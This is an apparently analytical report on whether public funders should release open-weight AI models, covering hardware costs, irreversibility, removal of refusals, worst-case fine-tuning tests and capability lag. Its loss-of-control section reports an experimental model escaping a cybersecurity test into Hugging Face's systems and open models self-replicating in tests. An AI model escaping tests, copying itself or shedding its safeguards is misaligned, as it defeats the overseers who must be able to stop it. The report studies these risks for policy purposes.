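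The pair of Macs would suit one user or a small office, but not a city's residents. At 8 bits, a Mac has to read about 42 GB of Muse Spark Open's weights for every token, and its memory delivers 1.2 terabytes a second. That limits a single conversation to about 29 tokens a second, or perhaps twice as many if the two machines split each step between them. One person can work comfortably at that speed.

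Owning the hardware rarely saves money. APXML lists a hosted price for GLM-5.2 of $4.40 per million output tokens, so the price of one Mac would buy about five billion tokens. Someone who buys the Mac is paying for privacy and control. For everyone else, open weights mainly provide a choice of hosts. Meta named seven platforms offering Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, and a customer who dislikes one can move to another and keep the same model. Fable's customers couldn't do that in June. For a foreign government, the value of this choice depends on where the hosts are located, because Washington can also give orders to an American cloud company.

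The cost of hardware limits misuse as well as public benefit. Neither a teenager with an ordinary laptop nor a village school can run GLM-5.2. But the cost is much lower for someone who needs the model only briefly. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, sixteen of them cost about $1,150 for a day or $420,000 for a year. A criminal group may need only the day, while a public service needs the whole year. Hardware costs therefore deter casual misuse far better than determined misuse, and they burden public services most.

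A funder also can't assume that the barrier will stay the same. Memory became much more expensive in 2026. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculates that Apple's memory upgrade cost about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the equivalent one in 2025. Over the longer run, though, developers have made smaller models more capable, and a model that fits on two gaming cards today can do things that needed a data centre a few years ago.

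### What Europe's public supercomputers produced

Public computing is the usual answer to the hardware problem, and Europe has several years of experience with it. BLOOM was the first large test. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained the model in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris. Training used 384 graphics processors for just under four months, or about a million processor hours, on a public grant worth roughly €3 million. BLOOM had 176 billion weights, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3, and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

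BLOOM showed that researchers outside the big companies could build a model of that size in the open and explain how they did it. Tan and colleagues credit BLOOM, and work by the volunteer groups LAION and EleutherAI on other public supercomputers, with starting a wave of open projects. One of these was FineWeb, a text collection later used to train Apertus. Some of the community's early image models matched or beat similar ones from closed laboratories.

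BLOOM did much less to reduce dependence. It came out more than two years after GPT-3 and trailed commercial models of similar size in English. At 16 bits it needed 352 GB of memory, more than most of its intended users had, and no public body ran it as a lasting service for them. Four months after BLOOM's release, ChatGPT drew the public to a closed product. BigScience published a version of BLOOM that followed instructions better, but it never trained a successor of similar ambition. The grant had paid for a model, but not for the permanent team and new computing time needed every year to keep the project useful.

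Many European groups then trained models for their own languages, such as Minerva for Italian, Poro for Finnish and NorMistral for Norwegian, mostly with public computing grants. Tan and colleagues say these models succeeded in their languages, but a limited supply of computing was split among so many groups that none had enough for a frontier model. More recent projects cover many languages at once. The largest, OpenEuroLLM, began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres, led by Charles University in Prague. It has a budget of €37.4 million, plus supercomputer time, and aims to build a family of fully open models for all the official EU languages and several others. Its early releases were small single-language models of about two billion weights, useful mainly to researchers comparing training data.

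OpenEuroLLM runs until early 2028, so it is too early for a final judgment. It addresses the fragmentation by combining the work of many countries. It doesn't remove the dependence on foreign hardware, because Europe's public supercomputers use graphics processors from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. The US government has restricted exports of such chips to China for years and could in principle extend the restrictions to Europe. Possession also helps here, because a processor already installed in Finland would keep working under new export restrictions, although it will need replacing within several years.

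Europe's experience suggests that public computing can free governments from foreign suppliers for tasks such as translation and document search, where a model well behind the best is good enough. Europe's public projects have not yet produced an alternative to those suppliers for tasks that need the strongest model available, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do.

### Who gains most from a free model

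Safety researchers who oppose release can also argue that it strengthens those who are already powerful, because a free model is worth most to whoever has the most computers, data and staff to use it. At 16 processors per copy, a security service with 10,000 processors could run 625 copies of GLM-5.2 at once, while a civil rights group might struggle to afford the processors for one. The service could use its copies to read citizens' messages, and the developer could not stop it. Large companies can likewise build a public model into their own products and sell it back to the public.

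Bove reports that Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal was effective because Anthropic controlled the weights. If the models had been downloadable, the department or any other military could have run them without Anthropic's permission.

Advocates of release find this example alarming for a different reason: only one company's judgement stood in the way of those uses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned more generally in August 2026 that if a few people, companies or governments control "superintelligence", everyone else will be worse off (Chan 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Zuckerberg is not a reliable source for this argument, since Meta competes with the leading closed developers and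 had itself gone closed four months earlier. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the non-profit Forethought, argue the case more carefully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. The researchers argue that a small group with sole control of very capable AI might no longer need them, and could seize power even in an established democracy.

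However, one of their remedies is to share access to the strongest systems among several institutions, so that no single group has them to itself. Parliaments, courts, regulators and allied governments could jointly hold or use a model without anyone publishing the weights, so their argument does not establish a need for public download. Seger and colleagues likewise suggested in 2023 that developers could spread influence over AI by giving the public a say in important decisions. Both proposals rely on promises from the people they are supposed to restrain. Once the public has downloaded the weights, access no longer depends on those promises.

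National independence is a weaker reason for public release than it appears. A government that trains a model and runs it on its own computers is already safe from a foreign supplier's decisions, even if nobody else can download the model. Public release helps outsiders, such as a city with a different government from the capital, a start-up, or a country too small to train its own model. AI Singapore could build on Apertus without asking permission from the Swiss government, which cannot now take the model away. Access by treaty or contract would be much better for such users than no access, but they would still depend on a supplier.

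## Working out what cannot be undone after release

A developer cannot take back copies of a public model that others have downloaded. A city can therefore keep running its copy whatever the developer later decides, and so can a criminal. Both the case for independence and the objection about recall rest on this fact. A funder therefore has to compare the control lost through release with the incomplete control that a closed developer has.

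### What stops working after a download

Besides watching for misuse and closing accounts, a host can limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards and shut the model down, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability. A developer loses all these controls over each downloaded copy, and may not know that the copy exists.

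*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has since had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same faults, OpenAI could not have rolled it back.

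Copies of released weights multiply quickly. Z.ai promised the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for late August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a two-week delay for safety work before that date. By 6 September the model's page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads and 37 compressed versions. Repeated and automated downloads inflate such counts, so the number of people who hold the file is much lower. But a recall would fail if it missed even one person willing to share a copy.

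Casper and colleagues note that anyone running a model can switch off the filters supplied with it, and that enough tampering can undo any model's refusals, although researchers are trying to make this harder. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.ai, cites research in which further training on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards. A hospital that adapts a public model to its own records could weaken the model's safeguards in this way without noticing.

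Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to modify one themselves. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for derivatives whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, made to run on ordinary computers. The totals are approximate because the company sorted the models with a language model and didn't check the results by hand. An earlier search, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 models of this kind, of which Hugging Face had flagged only 16.52% under its content policy.

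Someone using a model for fraud has no reason to install a safer version, so corrections help mainly with accidents, where the user also wants the fault gone. Even honest users may have good reasons to delay installing a corrected version, for example because they have tested only the old one. Corrections take longer still to reach people who use modified versions of the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 7% of downloads went to models that people had modified in two or more successive rounds. Everyone in such a chain would have to repeat their changes on the corrected original before the users at the end received the fix.

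Casper and colleagues accept that, even after release, a model becomes much less accessible when platforms stop offering it. Action against the main distributors might also help, because 10a Labs traced 52% of the compressed copies to three accounts. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, though 10a Labs reports that further copies remain elsewhere.

The release of a model cannot be undone, but the harm from it may be temporary. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as maintainers fix those flaws, but instructions for making a pathogen do not go out of date in the same way.

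### Why release-day tests can miss later abilities

Tests before release measure what a model can do with the training and tools it has at the time. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, with some very large gains. According to the GLM-5.3 model card, both use the same base model, the product of pretraining, and "every gain comes from post-training".

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
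|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known bugs in software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit software flaws, with two hours for each of 869 tasks | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |
| ExploitBench | Advance through the stages of an attack on a browser component | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Complete long tasks through a computer's command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |

Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber abilities developed faster than the company expected. A public funder testing GLM-5.2 in June would have seen it solve 29 tasks on ExploitGym and would have had no obvious reason to expect 105 from the same base two months later.

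These figures do not show what an ordinary downloader could have achieved. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the additional post-training as substantial, and Z.ai has data, staff and computing power that few others can match. But outsiders can sometimes improve a model's performance considerably with few resources. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors, and also made the model reason for longer before answering. The number of questions it answered correctly in a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 to 17. The worked solutions came from a Google model that did not exist when Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so nobody could have run the same test before release.

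AI systems can now do some of this work. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model by training it further. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that Locus, a research system from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7% and beat the human baseline when given a huge amount of computing power. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 39.8%, up from 31.7% for GLM-5.2. As open-weight models get better at improving other open-weight models, the skill needed to bring out a hidden ability is likely to become less of a barrier.

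A model can also become more useful to an attacker without any change to its weights. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3.45% of CyberGym tasks when given the least information about the target and 17.12% when given the most. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it run code and use files. Anyone can write better software of this kind years after the model's release.

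Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could later modify it to do, and should try such modifications themselves before release. This is much better than testing only the finished product, but testers can only use methods they know. Some writers on AI safety forums would therefore judge models by the computing power spent on pretraining, which roughly limits what later modification can bring out. Such a rule would have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike. It would also hold back large models that turn out to be harmless, so high pretraining compute is a better reason for closer testing than for a ban.

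### How much control a closed developer has

A host can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos within hours of the government's order. Hall describes a more worrying case, in which an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the company had permanently deactivated the model, according to notes in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Keeping the weights private let OpenAI switch the model off, though it did not prevent the break-in.

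A developer that offers only hosted access to a model can no longer control its use if someone steals the weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats theft and public release as similar problems. According to the paper, authorities might still stop the spread if only a few people have the weights, but would find it very hard to verify that nobody had made another copy. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A public project could be more exposed than a large company, because a university computing centre serves many research groups and may have a small security team.

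Competitors can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and the s1 experiment did it on a tiny scale with a Google model. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the company hosting the original can't withdraw it.

Safeguards on closed models fail too. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. But the host of a closed model has an advantage, because it may notice the failed attempts, close the account and fix the weakness for every user at once.

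How much these gaps matter depends on who is trying to use the model. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a state agency or well-funded criminal group may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or use a similar foreign model. A lone fraudster or a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't do most of these. Closed access therefore restrains the most capable attackers least, and it may delay some defenders longer than it delays those attackers. It works best against casual misusers, who gain the most from a free download.

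### What waiting is worth

Since nobody can reverse a release, a developer may do better to host the model for a while and decide later. An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is better. Suppose a public laboratory has finished a model and is planning for the next two years. Release brings benefits worth 10 a year. With probability p, the model proves harmful and also causes damage of 100 a year.

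The laboratory could instead host the model for the first period. Fewer people can use it, so the benefit is 7, and the example assumes that a harmful model does as much damage as it would after release. By the end of the period the laboratory knows which kind of model it has. It releases a safe one and withdraws a harmful one. The expected values are:

release now = 2 × 10 − 2 × 100p = 20 − 200p

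host first = (7 − 100p) + 10 × (1 − p) = 17 − 110p

Waiting gives up a benefit of 3. If the model is harmful, withdrawing it avoids damage of 100 in the second period but gives up a benefit of 10, for a net gain of 90. If p is the probability that the model is harmful, waiting is better when 90p is greater than 3, which means p is above 1/30, or about 3.3%. A laboratory that is 95% sure its model is safe should still host it first, because the remaining 5% is above that threshold.

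Offering the model to nobody is also an option, and its value is zero. Immediate release is worse than that when p is above 10%, and hosting first is worse when p is above about 15.5%.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold:

| Change to the example | Host first if p is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.3% |
| The host's safeguards prevent half the damage in the first period | 2.1% |
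| Hosting brings a benefit of 4 instead of 7 | 6.7% |
| Hosting reveals only half of harmful models, and the laboratory releases the rest | 6.7% |
| Attackers have a 50% chance of getting an equally harmful model elsewhere by the second period | 7.5% |
| Hosting teaches the laboratory nothing, so it releases every model | Never |

The last row matters most to anyone designing a delay. If the laboratory learns nothing, hosting first is worth 17 − 200p, always 3 less than immediate release. A waiting period is useful only if someone is studying the model's use, running tests or preparing defences, and the results can change the decision. A laboratory that has promised to publish the weights on a fixed date has given up most of the value of waiting.

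The case for waiting is also weaker when hosting preserves little of the benefit. If the benefit falls to 4 and hosting reveals only half of harmful models, waiting beats immediate release only when p is above 13.3%. At that point both options are worth less than zero, so the laboratory should not offer the model at all. Advocates of release are right to complain about hosted services that are slow, expensive or closed to foreigners, because each fault lowers the first-period benefit.

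The size of the possible damage matters more than any of these changes. If the damage is 10,000 instead of 100, waiting is better whenever p is above 0.03%. Two people can agree on every step of the argument and still reach opposite conclusions if one is thinking of better phishing emails and the other of a pandemic.

Commey's model replaces the two fixed periods with continuous time and separates attackers from defenders. Each group finds a substitute for a withheld model at a random moment. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the chance that release would have given it something it would otherwise lack.

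In Commey's starting case, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they would wait an average of about 13 and 17 months for a substitute. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have none. Release would then add more to defence than to sophisticated attack, if the model were equally useful for both. But casual misusers with no other source would gain almost its full benefit, and Commey counts them separately.

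The same model gives the chance that a head start for chosen defenders works. They have to put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders finish their work, λ is the attackers' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need five months on average and attackers need the 13 months of the starting case, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, it succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it forever barely helps. A funder who wants to delay release should therefore ask how quickly defenders can act.

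Commey also compares four policies, with a one-time penalty for release because nobody can recall a released model. In the starting case, a head start followed by release narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards is best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, permanent hosting in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Permanent hosting is best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The comparison shows that irreversibility alone does not justify either "always release" or "never release".

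### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system pursues something its operators do not want and they cannot stop it. Unlike misuse, it does not require anyone to intend the harm.

Some writers on AI safety forums argue that nobody has a plan for preventing this with open-weight models. A company that runs its own model has reasons to monitor it and limit what it can do, but once a very capable model is public, thousands of people will run it, and some will take no precautions. Worldwide restrictions would take years to negotiate, while open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that no developer can make open-weight models permanently safe against misuse or loss of control, because the models are outside anyone's central control.

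Other safety researchers worry more about what happens inside the leading companies. They expect the most capable systems to appear there first, and hope that well-controlled closed models will be strong enough to contain a rogue open one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats open-weight models and loss of control separately. It discusses misuse under open-weight models, while its section on loss of control deals largely with companies that automate their own AI development. Containment would depend on open models lagging well behind closed ones, and a successful capstone would shorten that lag.

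Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release increases this risk compared with closed release. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in that judgement. However, the OpenAI break-in gives the judgement some support, since the model that escaped its test was closed.

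The disagreement comes partly from treating two questions as one. Tse and colleagues are right that there is little evidence that release makes a model more likely to act against its operator, but release does make such a model harder to stop. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that current open-weight models could already spread to other computers in tests against simple targets. It notes that a closed model acting on its own would first have to obtain or recreate its weights. Release removes that obstacle. *The Closing Window* warns that shutting down a released model could be extraordinarily difficult if it were both catastrophically dangerous and able to keep itself running.

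No public project has yet built a model like that, and loss of control is a poor reason to withhold a translation model or the present Apertus. For a capstone near the frontier, a funder should ask for tests of whether the model can copy itself and obtain computing power, even if it has behaved well in every other test. The model's size also matters, because the authorities could look in data centres for a dangerous model that needed sixteen specialised processors but would have little chance of finding every copy of one that ran on two gaming cards.

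## Measuring how much a release adds to existing risk

Releasing a model with a dangerous ability does less harm if wrongdoers can already get the same ability elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. A funder who ignores marginal risk may block a release that would change very little. But small increases in risk can add up to a large one over a long series of releases, and a funder who considers only marginal risk may approve them all.

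### Estimating marginal risk in six steps

The usual method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which adapted it from computer security. Most of the paper's 25 authors worked at universities or non-profits, and a few worked at companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps, which the table shows with the paper's two examples from early 2024.

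| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Faked sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long used automated tools | People have long used Photoshop and face-swapping software |
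| 3. Describe existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, protect systems in layers and pay for reports of flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals using open models this way | Many cases, because non-experts can use open models adapted to depict a particular person |
| 5. Judge how easily defenders could respond | Fairly easily, since they can use the models too | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
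| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first example and a considerable amount in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete, including the 2023 paper in which Seger and colleagues set out the proliferation objection. They considered those studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

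The result depends heavily on the baseline in step four. An analyst can compare an open model with a web search, with models people can already download, or with the same model behind a hosted service. For a funder choosing between release and hosting, the hosted service is the right baseline. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that it is safe, because a host's safeguards also fail. Comparing the model with existing downloads instead tests whether an attacker would gain anything new.

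The method spread quickly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, restated the six steps within months. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department used marginal risk in its report to the president on open-weight models. The report advised the government to monitor these models rather than restrict them. Developers have used the idea to justify releases. Government laboratories now produce much of the evidence needed for step four.

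Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh added risk against added benefit, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Its results also go out of date. In 2024 the researchers knew of no criminals using open models to find software flaws, and they assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Open models have since become far better at attacking computer systems, so anyone who quotes the 2024 result today has to repeat the analysis first.

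### Testing what a hostile user could get

Worst-case testing is meant to account for tampering. Before release, the developer acts as an attacker would, making a private copy of the model as dangerous as it can, and measures the result.

In 2025, OpenAI measured the added risk of releasing gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions the company wanted to answer: whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

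In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. The team trained copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, and kept these copies private.

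The team used two kinds of baseline. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking represented what an attacker could already download. A version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals represented the most an attacker could get by evading a host's safeguards. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High.

The extra training helped a lot in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it roughly equalled o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the unaltered gpt-oss. The exception was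 a new set of troubleshooting questions that OpenAI had commissioned from experts, on which gpt-oss was clearly better.

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved almost nothing. The tests included simulated networks and competition puzzles that involve breaking into a practice program. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and no model got through a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would attract attention.

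OpenAI's internal safety group accepted that gpt-oss had not reached High, and the company released it. Wallace and colleagues list sources of error in both directions. They did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so gpt-oss looked more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they used small training sets and simple tools, and did no further pretraining, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. The company was also judging its own product. Even so, this was a much harder test than the usual practice of counting how often the released version refuses.

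The cybersecurity result is out of date. Wallace and colleagues attributed the small gains to general failings such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and giving up too early. Newer open models have fewer of these failings, and post-training alone made GLM-5.3 far better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws. A public laboratory can copy the design of the gpt-oss study, but it can't assume that its own model would resist hostile training as gpt-oss did.

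### How far open models trail closed ones

To measure capability lag, an evaluator usually takes an open model's score, finds the first closed model that scored as well, and counts the time between the two releases.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this for cyber abilities in July 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tests of particular skills. It did less well in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

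The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, tested the same model independently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also put its cyber abilities level with Claude Opus 4.6, but put its overall abilities level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it. CAISI combines many tests using item response theory, a statistical method also used for school examinations. The method estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. If one model is d points ahead of another on CAISI's scale, then:

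ratio of their odds of solving a task = 10^(d/400)

If the weaker model solves half of a set of equally difficult tasks, its odds of solving each one are 1 to 1. A model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91% of the tasks.

Later in July the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed the model above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models. In the simulated network attack it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two closed models succeeded in six and seven. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

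Two other series cover a wider range of models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and found in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind closed models since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch, reported in October that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

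| Source | Open model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
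| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |

The figures differ partly because a model can be closer to the frontier in some abilities than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind.

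Published tests also overstate the ability of many models, because the questions and answers can end up in the training data, so private tests are the better guide for judging danger. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for the closed model Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored significantly below 4.6 on CAISI's test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

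The frontier also moves in jumps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its July figures could not predict how soon open models would match them. An open model just short of such a jump looks many months behind until it passes the jump, when it looks close. This may be why Barry found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than AISI had found on short tasks for the weaker GLM-5.2.

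Evaluators also differ in when they start and stop measuring the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, only because no better open model had replaced it. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, count about five months from the model's announcement to a comparable open model. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models.

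Even two indexes from the same company can rank the same model differently. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, above Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. On Raschka's index it was level with Fable 5.1. When the same tests are used for years, the best models eventually score close to the maximum and the gap seems to vanish, so SemiAnalysis scores each model against the best result of its own period. Interconnects, in *What comes next with open models*, judges that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

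A funder should therefore use a lag measured for the ability that causes concern. For cyber abilities in 2026, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate, so a waiting period based on Raschka's three months would be too short and one based on the 2025 figures too long.

### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology, although the possible harm is greater. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two recent studies that found language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology.

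The gpt-oss study is still the most detailed public account of worst-case testing for biology in an open model, but the model it tested is now well behind. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after ChatGPT Agent. General scores may not reflect ability in biology, and developers may have filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Still, a laboratory can no longer assume that every downloadable model is below the level at which OpenAI began to take special precautions.

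The 2026 studies give more evidence about refusals than about ability. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The safety non-profit SaferAI did compare abilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. If that is right, the lag in biology is about as short as the lag in cyber, and a public laboratory has to test biological ability directly.

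### Whether restraint by one laboratory matters

Advocates of release often reply that restraint by one public laboratory would change little, because others will publish similar models anyway. The evidence supports this argument when the model is no better than those that can already be downloaded. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose open-weight systems have "formidable capabilities". Developers outside China publish weights too, as Amazon did with Ergo on 1 December 2026.

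These companies have business reasons to keep publishing weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. By publishing the weights, Moonshot could let other companies run the model on their own machines and so reach far more users. A Swiss or Spanish decision to withhold a public model's weights would not change that incentive.

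The reply is much weaker for a model more capable than any already available for download, because it then depends on a forecast that somebody else will soon publish one as capable. Given the lags above, that forecast is often right, but companies change course, as Meta did twice in 2026. Chinese developers could stop publishing weights if their government ordered it or if they became strong enough to earn more from a closed model.

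Other developers' decisions also depend partly on what the public laboratory does. Competitors could use a fully open capstone's data and code to improve their own next models. If they did, the models that the release's defenders said were coming anyway would arrive sooner. A government that has promised to publish its best model is also in a poor position to ask others to withhold theirs.

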